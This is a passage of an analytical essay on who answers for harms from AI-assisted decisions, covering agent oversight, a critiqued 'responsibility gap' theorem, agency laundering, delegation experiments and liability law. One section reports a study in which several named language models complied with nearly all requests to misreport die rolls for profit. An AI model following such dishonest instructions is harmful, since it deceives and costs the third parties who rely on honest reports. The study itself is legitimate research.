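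Maximilian Kiener (2022) suggests that people can take responsibility simply by saying so, much as they can give permission by consenting. Someone who does this becomes answerable, meaning they owe others an explanation and justification, but they do not become liable to blame or punishment. They can do it even after the harm has occurred. Nyholm and Lang similarly want those involved in healthcare to voluntarily accept some responsibility for the results of AI systems that nobody can fully explain. Both proposals depend on somebody volunteering, and people may be less willing to volunteer when they have more to explain.

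Baum and Kiener's paper on oversight, written with two colleagues, concerns AI agents that take too many actions for anyone to review individually. In its main example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She would gain nothing by using the agent if she approved each message, so she sets rules in advance, including when it must consult her, then inspects its records afterwards and revises the rules. Because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, she is answerable for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault and did not volunteer to take responsibility.

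Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and argue that where to look for responsibility depends on the kind of failure. The weight of zero on defaults would be a failure of specification, so the person who set the objective would be accountable for it.

They also discuss two objections. The first is the familiar problem of luck, since two people who take the same precautions may have very different outcomes to answer for. This would be a serious problem if the unlucky one faced punishment, but it seems fair to ask more questions of someone whose system has caused a disaster. The second objection, that rules set in advance may create an illusion of control, is harder to dismiss. If nobody could have known which precaution was needed, the earlier opportunity to take one was of little use. The person in charge can then explain only how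 they tried to limit the risk.

### A proof that responsibility cannot always be assigned

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint, claim to prove that no system of individual responsibility can work for some groups of people and AI agents. They imagine dividing the responsibility for an outcome into shares and require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: anyone with a share must have had a causal effect on the outcome.
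- Foreseeability: nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given their own action and what they knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must reach some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

They are in tension. If two people may each bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, together they can bear at most 0.6, which leaves 0.4 that neither bears.

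The theorem applies only where there is a feedback loop, in which people and AI agents influence one another in a circle. Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. An AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop. The theorem states that the axioms cannot all hold if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for a loop of two and about 0.67 for a loop of three. The proof has three steps:

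1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability nobody else can have a share.
2. The members cannot fully predict the AI agents, so none of them can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By foreseeability, no share can be larger than that.
3. The *n* shares therefore total at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 when Λ is above the threshold. Completeness requires exactly 1.

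The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's invented examples, a trading firm's smallest loop has three members and Λ is 0.70. Each member can bear at most 0.30 of the responsibility, so the shares total at most 0.90 and at least 0.10 is left over. This calculation allows AI agents to hold shares. If only people can be responsible and the loop contains one person, at least 0.70 is left over.

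The theorem does not cover the original decision about the payment date. Tibebu and Shemtaga exclude cases where officials review the output of AI systems but feed nothing back to them during the same decision, however autonomous the systems are. The theorem could become relevant if the city's model kept adjusting the date in response to what officials did.

Two steps of the proof look unsound. The second does not account for how common the outcome is. Suppose a trading loop loses money on 95 days out of 100. Its members can foresee a loss tomorrow with 95% probability, even if they cannot predict a single trade. If Λ is 0.9, the proof limits that probability to at most 10%. A related bound in an appendix includes the outcome's overall probability, but the main proof leaves it out.

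The first step assumes that outsiders have no effect because they do not change the rules the loop's members follow. But someone who supplies the loop with data can change the result without changing any rule. A clerk who enters the wrong prices could cause the firm's losses and would deserve some of the responsibility.

Foreseeability and completeness also conflict in everyday cases that involve no AI. A driver who runs a red light might have a 1% chance of hitting someone. If he does, the foreseeability axiom limits his share of the responsibility to 0.01 and leaves nearly all of it unassigned. An official who read the city's full forecast and approved the date anyway would have foreseen a particular household's default with a probability of 4.5%, and so could bear at most 0.045 of the responsibility for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that responsibility can always be fully assigned below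 their threshold, but their argument assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which isn't true in the driver's case.

They also conclude that transparency and audits cannot remove the conflict as long as autonomy stays the same. But they count an AI agent as less autonomous when its supervisor's beliefs reveal more about the agent's own beliefs. As they acknowledge, transparency that helps the supervisor understand the agent better therefore lowers Λ and may bring it below the threshold.

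The paper's computer experiments cannot settle any of these doubts. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random groups and found leftover responsibility only where autonomy exceeded the threshold. But they calculated the leftover as 1 − *n*(1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ exceeds the threshold of 1 − 1/*n*, so the result was certain in advance. They say that the experiments check only internal consistency, and that the next step is to measure autonomy in real systems.

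### Whether responsibility has to add up

Even a flawless proof would matter only to someone who accepts completeness, the requirement that people share all the responsibility for a harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it partly by citing a principle of Roman law that every actionable harm has a defendant. But a harm is actionable only if somebody has a legal claim over it, so the principle does not cover pure accidents. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. He concludes that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. Under completeness, people would have to share all the responsibility for it, although none of them did anything wrong.

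The total can also exceed 1, since two people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite a legal rule that counts against completeness, under which each of several defendants may have to pay for the whole harm.

If the shares had to reach only a smaller total γ, the threshold would rise to 1 − γ/*n*. Two people who may each bear 0.3 can exactly meet a required total of 0.6. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the choice of γ is a moral question, not a mathematical one. They add that the conflict disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

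Without completeness, the versions of the city's case can have different answers. If nobody could have foreseen the lenders' response, the households suffered bad luck, and blaming the official would be unjust even if it made the total come to 1. If the department head, the analyst, the lawyers and the official each fell a little short, each deserves a little blame, and the rest need not be assigned to anyone. In both versions the official is still accountable to the council. The council can also ask the department head to say who was responsible for looking for side effects.

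## Using a model to avoid blame

The department head who gave nobody the job of looking for side effects may have overlooked the need for it. Another might have divided the work the same way on purpose, so that nobody could blame her for whatever went wrong. The council's inquiry would be equally confusing in both cases, and just as many households would default. But the second department head also did something wrong by planning the confusion, in addition to any part she had in the defaults.

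### Agency laundering

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham analyse this kind of wrong in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. People launder their agency by mixing their own part in a decision with the part played by a technology or procedure, so that others don't ask them to explain the decision. Criminals launder money in a similar way, by mixing illegal cash with legal income to hide where the cash came from.

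In their opening example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do so, but wants to avoid the anger of the colleagues who teach it. The chair appoints a committee of people who already want the subject gone. When the colleagues complain, the chair says the committee made the decision.

By their definition, a person launders their agency if five conditions hold:

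1. The person is morally responsible with respect to some domain, such as a curriculum.
2. The person ensures that something else (a process, a person or an entity) has some causal responsibility in that domain.
3. The person openly or implicitly credits its actions with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. Through conditions 2 and 3, the person obscures how far their own causal responsibility extends.
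5. Because of condition 4, the person does not adequately account for events in the domain for which they are morally responsible.

Condition 5 separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Suppose a different chair also wants to abolish the subject and knows that any full committee would vote to do so, but lets a committee decide because this chair believes departments should be democratic. This chair owes colleagues an explanation only for setting up the committee, and can give an honest one. The chair who picked the members also owes colleagues an explanation for choosing those people, but the colleagues do not know to ask for it.

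Rubel and colleagues treat merely blaming a computer as a plain denial of responsibility, which others can challenge, rather than as laundering. Laundering does not require a bad decision, since the chair may have been right about the subject.

One real case that Rubel and colleagues discuss is Houston's school district, which used a statistical system called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of students' progress. But progress depends on much besides the teacher, and according to the American Statistical Association, most studies find that teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores such systems use. The district told teachers they were losing their jobs for being ineffective, but the scores could not establish that they were. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district laundered its responsibility for the dismissals.

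Courts in Wisconsin consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In the Loomis case, the state's supreme court ruled that judges must support a sentence with factors independent of the score, so a judge still has to give their own reasons.

An organization can also use a forecast to launder agency. Uber tells its drivers when it expects high demand and higher fares. If enough drivers respond, the higher fares disappear, and drivers who went out to earn them feel tricked. Uber's chief executive at the time said that the market set the price, not the company. Rubel and colleagues object that Uber had designed the pricing system and used the prediction to get drivers onto the road. A city would be doing much the same if it published a forecast to influence lenders and then attributed their reaction to the market.

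### Three officials

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carol run the benefit programmes of three cities. Each approves the same new payment date, and each city has 1,500 extra defaults. They all meet the first three conditions, because each is responsible for the programme, used a model to help make the decision and told the council that the model was reliable.

| | What the official did | What the official tells the council | What the council does not learn |
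|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Checked the model's record and relied on it in good faith | She chose the model, trusted it because of its record and approved its advice | Nothing important |
| Ben | Told staff not to send him the full output, because he suspected bad news | The summary did not mention defaults | He had asked not to be told |
| Carol | Had a choice of two equally accurate models and picked the one that gives no reasons, so that nobody could question her | The model has an excellent record | Why she preferred it |

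Anna meets neither condition 4 nor condition 5. She has explained her decision to rely on the model, which is the decision that needs explaining. Ben meets both conditions, although everything he says is true. If he told the council about his instruction, he would not be laundering, but he might still be to blame for his ignorance. Carol also meets both. Rubel and colleagues use the term "preemptive laundering" for setting up a system expressly to avoid being held to account.

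A council would find it hard to tell Carol apart from an official who bought the same model for its better forecasts. The council could ask which other models were available and why she turned them down. If one of them was equally accurate, cost no more, and provided explanations for its outputs, she would need a good reason for having rejected it.

Anna could still become a launderer afterwards. Rubel and colleagues argue that a toy manufacturer would be laundering if it responded to a child's injury by saying that nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do. Anna would be doing something similar if she drew attention away from her decision to use the model by telling the council that it was too complex for anyone to be responsible.

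She might even believe this. Intention is not one of the five conditions, and Rubel and colleagues leave open how far laundering has to be intentional. If a person can do it by accident, the concept also covers outcomes that nobody made hard to trace on purpose. Someone who launders by accident has not tried to deceive the council, but still owes it a better explanation.

People, like technology, can also be used to avoid blame. A city might give an official no time to check a model's recommendations, then point to the official's signature when something goes wrong. The official would take the blame, and nobody would ask who designed the process. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

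Plausible deniability is easily confused with laundering, which involves failing to give an explanation that one owes. Plausible deniability means being able to deny that one knew or intended something because nobody can prove otherwise. Ben has it as long as his instruction stays secret. An honest official can also have it by chance, if no record shows what they read, and might never use it.

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the term "moral outsourcing" for placing responsibility for ethical decisions on something external, often an algorithm. The term is broader than agency laundering. A newspaper that blamed "the algorithm" for the defaults would be engaging in moral outsourcing but not laundering its own agency, because it was never responsible for the payment date.

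### Whether delegation makes people less honest

Economists first studied this question with human delegates. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Participants who hired an agent could profit from a selfish division without choosing it themselves. Recipients received significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing.

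*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegating to machines has a similar effect. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for reporting a 2, and so on. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. In the second study, with 801 people, those assigned to a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. The results for those who delegated were very similar in both studies.

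| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial most closely resembles how a city uses a model to select an intervention. A person could turn the dial towards profit without having to write "report a 6 when the roll is 2". Similarly, an official can ask a model for fewer evictions without having to write "put more households into debt".

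The percentages probably exaggerate the effect of the dial. It had seven settings, and if only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, a person choosing at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues got the same main results when they analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, but carelessly choosing a middle setting would raise those numbers too. They had predicted more cheating with the vaguer methods because these offer more plausible deniability. That explanation is reasonable, but their questions about participants' moral emotions produced no clear results to support it.

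About half of the participants delegated whatever the method, although the researchers had also expected more to do so when the instructions could be vague. People took advantage of vague instructions when they had them, but showed little sign of seeking them out. The results of a supplementary study are less reassuring about officials like Carol. Participants who chose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

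In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and asked both for about the same amount of cheating. When someone asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Across this study and a similar one about taxes, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though refusing cost them money. In the tax study, participants intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

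These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tested was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each participant's instructions. Such a ban would not help much with the payment date, because a request to reduce evictions contains nothing to refuse. A human adviser might object to a plan that puts households into debt, but a model that scores only evictions does not take the debt into account.

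### Whether observers blame people less

Delegating to another person can reduce blame. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) describes an experiment in which participants could divide money fairly, divide it unfairly or delegate the choice, and others could punish them. Delegating an unfair choice shifted the punishment, and this prospect strongly motivated participants to delegate. *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) found that people who chose selfishly through an intermediary were punished less even when the intermediary had only unfair options. An official whose signature is a formality may therefore be blamed despite having no real choice.

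But an obvious attempt to shift blame can fail. *Shifting blame?* (Garofalo and Rott, 2018) describes an experiment in which either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced an unfair decision. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced it. Spokespersons tended to express regret instead of explaining why the decision was necessary, and recipients seem to have taken this as an attempt to avoid blame.

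The evidence about machines is mixed. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 participants at a German university solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a third person's payment. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm with the same error rate in the other. The third person could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

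The average adjustment was a reward even after a failure. In the algorithm group, people who had relied on their own wrong answer received an average of €0.85, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30, a significant difference (p = 0.041). In the human group, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, and the difference was not significant.

Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment. Delegating had a significant advantage with the algorithm but not with a person, which does not establish that the two advantages differ. The advantage was about €0.35 larger with the algorithm, but a rough calculation from the published averages and p-values gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that gap, so chance could easily explain it. Participants were also not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm than to a person (56% against 46%).

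A larger experiment found no difference in punishment between people advised by an AI and people advised by a person. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, asked 60 people to choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices, knowing what the advice recommended and whether a person or GPT-4 had written it. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

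Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice, 4.34 when the advice had been to act selfishly, and 6.12 when it had been to act generously. Selfish advice from the AI reduced punishment about as much as selfish advice from a person (4.33 points against 4.35). Evaluators considered selfish decision-makers more responsible when the advice came from AI, but did not punish them more.

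This experiment is the closest comparison to an official approving a model's recommendation, because a person still makes the final choice. It suggests that "the model advised it" is only a partial excuse, and no better than having followed a human adviser. It also suggests why Ben preferred not to know. People who ignored good advice were punished most, so an official who expects to go ahead anyway has a reason to avoid being warned.

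Using AI may even increase the blame a person receives. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants attributed more responsibility for a morally bad outcome to a person who had worked with an AI system than to one who had worked with another person. Leib and colleagues' responsibility ratings fit this result. If people hesitate to hold a machine responsible, they may assign more of the responsibility to the person working with it.

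### From the laboratory to a city

These experiments involved little money. Someone who reported a 6 every time in the die-rolling task earned 60 cents, while an honest person averaged 35 cents. Decision-makers who chose selfishly without advice lost an average of about 65 pence to punishment. An official may have a career to protect, which could make avoiding blame much more tempting. But officials also face journalists and auditors, who have more reason to investigate than a stranger in an experiment does.

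The people who judged delegation in these experiments were told who might have delegated, to whom or to what, and with what result. A household in the city might learn years later that a study had linked the payment date to its default, after the official had left and the lenders had changed their terms again. By then people might have forgotten that a model was involved, or that might be all they remembered about the decision. None of these experiments shows which is more likely, or how it would affect blame.

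They also don't test laundering itself, which works by concealing something from the people who would assign blame. Garofalo and Rott's result suggests that concealment could increase punishment once others notice it. Suppose, using Leib and colleagues' figures, that Ben expects 6.12 points of punishment if he reads a warning and ignores it, and 5.41 if he never receives one. If the council would add three points on discovering that he had avoided the warning, avoiding it reduces his expected punishment only when the chance of discovery is below 0.71/3, or about 24%.

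### When the model keeps the evidence

A model can raise that chance. A human adviser who expected lenders to change their terms might have told the official informally, or kept quiet, and nobody could have proved it later. The city's model produced a written forecast. Its objective was also explicit, so the council can see that it gave no weight to defaults. A mayor who tells an adviser to bring down evictions rarely writes down how many defaults would be acceptable in return.

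If the city kept the model and its inputs, the council could also rerun the model with a different weight on defaults and see whether it still recommends the new date. Nobody can repeat a conversation with a human adviser from three years ago under different instructions. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, though they did not test this.

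The advantage depends on what somebody decided to store, and Carol chose her model because it would leave so little of a record. A stored forecast also shows what the model predicted, which may not be what the official read. An official who knows that the city keeps every answer can avoid asking questions whose answers might be embarrassing. But the questions an official does ask are evidence too. If Ben's staff asked the model about evictions, rents and administrative costs but never about debt, the council can ask who decided to leave debt out.

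## What the law requires as proof, and where it has relaxed the requirement

A council can question an official about a gap in the record without proving that the gap harmed anyone, but a household that sues for compensation has to prove, among other things, that somebody's wrong caused its loss. Courts and legislators have relaxed this requirement in several ways, mostly for people who suffer injury or property damage and seldom for people who only lose money.

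### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the household would first have to show that the city owed it a duty of care. This is difficult when a loss is purely financial, meaning it does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. In the English case of Spartan Steel (1972), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but not the £1,767 profit on metal it could not melt while the power was off.

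A loan default is also a purely financial loss, which English negligence law usually does not compensate. Courts make exceptions, for example when a professional gives careless advice to a client who relies on it, but the city never advised anyone to borrow. The household might face another obstacle in the United States, where people cannot sue the federal government for negligence over policy choices that the law leaves to an official's discretion. Many states protect their cities in a similar way.

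The household would then have to prove a breach, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to an analysis of the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). A summary that left out 1,500 predicted defaults would be good evidence of a breach.

The household must next prove factual causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it would more likely than not have avoided the default if the city had taken care. If the breach was leaving out the warning, this depends on whether the official would have kept the old date after reading it and whether the household would then have avoided default. If each is 60% likely and the two are independent, the chance of both is only 36%. A court that decides them one at a time might still rule for the household, because it treats anything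 more likely than not as established.

Finally, the harm must not be too remote. In the Wagon Mound case (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled oil into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding ignited the oil, and the fire burned a wharf. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australia, held that the ship's charterer was not liable for the fire because a reasonable person could not have foreseen that the oil would burn on water. The city would struggle to call the defaults unforeseeable, since its own model had predicted them. It would probably argue instead that the lenders' free choices broke the chain of causation.

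### Why courts look for a doubled risk

Group statistics can meet the balance of probabilities when an act has more than doubled a risk, because the minimum probability of causation, 1 − 1/RR (where RR is the relative risk), is then above one half. In 1995 a US federal appeals court heard claims from families who blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk, and none of the families' experts on group statistics claimed that it had.

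If 3.0% of households would have defaulted under the old date, the risk ratio is 1.5, which shows only that the probability of causation is at least one third. A household could meet the standard with these figures alone only if the default rate under the new date exceeded 6%. The city could therefore cause up to 3,000 extra defaults without owing compensation to any household.

A ratio of 1.5 does not rule out the new date as the cause of a given default. One third is only the minimum probability that it was, and if the new date also prevented 1,000 defaults, the true probability is 56%. Even if the probability is exactly one third, so that each rejected claim is more likely to be rightly rejected than wrongly, a court that rejected all 4,500 claims would be wrong about the 1,500 defaults that the new date caused.

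Evidence about a particular household, such as when it took out its loan, can still strengthen or weaken its case.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

An earthquake struck the Italian city of L'Aquila at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April 2009, killing 309 people and injuring 1,600. Courts later had to decide whether an official's reassurances had led particular victims to stay indoors.

*Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018) describes the events that led to the trial. Small earthquakes had shaken the area since December, including more than 100 in March. After a stronger one on 30 March, the national civil protection agency called a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, its scientific advisory body, for the next day. Shortly before the meeting, the agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television station that the tremors were normal for the area and that there was no danger.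 He did not correct this at the press conference afterwards.

Families in L'Aquila traditionally left their homes after a strong tremor in case a stronger one followed. Two strong tremors struck in the hours before the disaster, at 22:48 and 00:39. Prosecutors argued that certain victims would normally have gone outside but stayed in because they believed De Bernardinis.

In October 2012 the trial court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, according to the case note *Victims of the earthquake v. Barberi et al*. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. According to The Scientist, the judges explained that a link between an expert's words and what some of the victims did could be proved only in his case. Italy's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation,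 ended the case in November 2015. It rejected the appeals against the acquittals, according to INGV (the national institute of geophysics and volcanology), and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

The courts considered each victim separately and relied on testimony to answer three questions. A court could ask similar questions about a household that defaulted.

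| About each victim | About each household |
|---|---|
| Did the victim find the message reassuring? | Did the lenders offer the household their new terms? |
| Was the message decisive in the choice to stay indoors? | Were those terms decisive in the choice to borrow? |
| If the victim had gone outside, would they still have been outside at 3:32? | Without the loan, would the household have avoided default? |

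The last question matters because someone who would have gone outside at 00:39 but returned to bed by 3:00 would still have been in the building.

The defence argued that the victims had freely decided to stay indoors, which broke the causal chain. The trial court answered that their choice only seemed free, because the information they had received was incomplete and untrue. Crispi agrees with critics who think this answer confuses fault with causation. A message helps to cause a decision if the person treats it as a good reason to act, whether or not it is true. For example, a weather forecast can make someone cancel a trip even if it is accurate.

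The Court of Cassation also rejected the defence's argument, but it required both a generalisation about how most people behave in such circumstances and evidence that the message had in fact influenced the particular victim. A court that relied on the generalisation alone could convict someone merely because their conduct was dangerous, without establishing that it had done any harm. The generalisation is still necessary because the facts about one person alone would give a court no reasonable basis for explaining why that person acted as they did.

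Civil courts later reached different results for different families. In one case, a judge found that De Bernardinis's words could have influenced the population in general, then asked whether they had influenced the claimants' relatives. The court ordered the government to pay, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*. But in 2024 an appeal court ruled against the families of seven young victims, finding no certain evidence that the reassurance had affected how the seven behaved (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake*). ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024) reports that the court also ordered the relatives to pay legal costs.

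In another civil case in 2022, a court held some of the victims 30% responsible for their own deaths because they had imprudently stayed inside, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Earthquake in L'Aquila, the shock sentence*. Civil courts therefore attributed the decision to stay inside to an official's words for some victims and to carelessness for others.

Families in L'Aquila had unusually clear evidence for their claims. The victims' habit of going outside was well known, De Bernardinis had spoken only six days before the earthquake, and relatives could describe what the victims had done after previous tremors. A household in the city could seldom show so clearly whether it would have borrowed on the old terms. Some lawyers doubt that even L'Aquila was a suitable case for individual criminal liability. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato,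 Amato and colleagues, 2017), Domenico Notaro argues that criminal law is poorly suited to harms that grow out of collective disorganisation. Harm from the missing warning in the city's summary could be of this kind.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes these easier to prove.

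Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence on request, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, but it does not automatically presume that the defect caused the damage.

The court must presume a causal link in two other situations:

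- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- The claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, but shows that a causal link is likely.

The defendant may rebut either presumption. The directive does not define "likely". If it means more likely than not, the second presumption adds little in a country where that is already the standard of proof. It would help more in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true. A household that could establish only a one-third probability would need a court to interpret "likely" very broadly.

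Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party's act contributed to the damage. If the directive covered loan defaults, the vendor of a defective model could not use the lenders' choices to reduce the damages it owed.

But the directive does not cover them. It compensates people for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, except for property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for such purposes. Financial losses count only when they result from one of these kinds of damage. Someone who developed depression after a default could in principle claim for the illness, but would have to prove that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. That would be hard when the model's full output had contained the warning.

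The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which left products first sold on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. This could matter for a model that its vendor keeps retraining.

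Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the necessary national laws, and many will probably be late. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted two states that had finished (Hungary and Croatia), 12 that had started and 13 that reported no significant progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October, so at least three have now finished. German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as a software supplier the claimant has not sued.

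Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, after the deadline. According to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), it would cover purely financial loss that results from lost or corrupted data. That still excludes the defaults. In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI systems as products, but Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that the consultation runs until January 2027 and the law has not yet changed.

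### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have covered fault-based claims for any kind of damage that national law compensates, which could include purely financial loss. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system to produce an output or fail to produce one.

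This would have done little for the household, which would still have had to prove that the output led to its default, and it cannot prove that. According to the proposal's preamble, the directive also did not need to cover cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person assessed that advice before acting on it. An official approved the payment date, so the directive would probably not have covered it.

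The European Parliament debated the subject again in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that Europe already had enough regulation in the AI Act. The AI Act regulates how companies develop and use AI systems, but it does not give someone like the household a general right to compensation.

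### California's ban on one defence

California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under that section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. It would stop the city from arguing that the model alone was to blame, but the city could still argue that the household would have defaulted anyway or that the lenders were at fault. The household would have to prove everything it had to prove before.

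The section refers only to "harm", so its wording does not exclude financial loss. But it removes a defence without creating a right to compensation, and California courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled against businesses that had lost customers after a gas leak led thousands of people to leave the area, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property.

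### Paying in proportion

The balance of probabilities is an all-or-nothing rule. In the English case of Hotson (1987), a boy injured his hip in a fall, and a hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75% chance that he would have become disabled even with prompt treatment and awarded him 25% of the full damages. The House of Lords overturned the award because it was more likely than not that the hospital's mistake had made no difference.

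Courts have made exceptions, including market-share liability. In Sindell (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered claims over DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that had caused cancer in some of their daughters. The daughters could not prove which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court allowed them to recover damages from each company in proportion to its market share, provided that the companies they sued had together supplied a substantial part of the market. The household's problem is different because it knows who moved the payment date but not whether the new date caused its default.

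English courts have relaxed the requirement for this second kind of proof in cases of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In Sienkiewicz (2011), an employer's asbestos had raised a woman's risk of the disease by 18% over the risk from the general environment. That figure alone showed only that the probability that the employer's asbestos caused her cancer was at least 15% (1 − 1/1.18), but the UK Supreme Court held the employer liable because it had materially increased her risk. Courts have limited this exception to a small group of diseases, so it does not extend to debt.

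The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed a more general solution in 1984. In cases of mass exposure, a defendant would pay each victim a share of the damages equal to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. Suppose each default costs a household $3,000. With a probability of one third, the city would pay $1,000 to each of the 4,500 households that defaulted. The total of $4.5 million would equal the full cost of the 1,500 extra defaults. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the city would pay nothing, but if the default rate had risen to slightly over 6%, it would pay more than $18 million, about twice the cost of the extra defaults.

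Proportional payment gives the city a better incentive to avoid harm, but it pays no household the right amount. If the new date prevented no defaults, the 1,500 households whose defaults it caused receive a third of their losses, and the other 3,000 receive money for defaults it did not cause. If it caused 2,500 defaults and prevented 1,000, a payment of $4.5 million covers only the net increase of 1,500, so the households it harmed receive less because others benefited.

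Courts award proportional damages for some purely financial losses. In Allied Maples (1995), solicitors had given a company careless advice about a purchase, and the company lost a chance to negotiate better terms. The Court of Appeal held that the company had to prove on the balance of probabilities that it would have tried to negotiate, but had to prove only a substantial chance that the other side would have agreed. Damages would then depend on the size of that chance. A household's claim might similarly depend on what lenders would have done under the old date. But the solicitors clearly owed their client a duty to protect it from financial loss, and the city may owe the household no such duty.

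### Judging the decision instead of the harm

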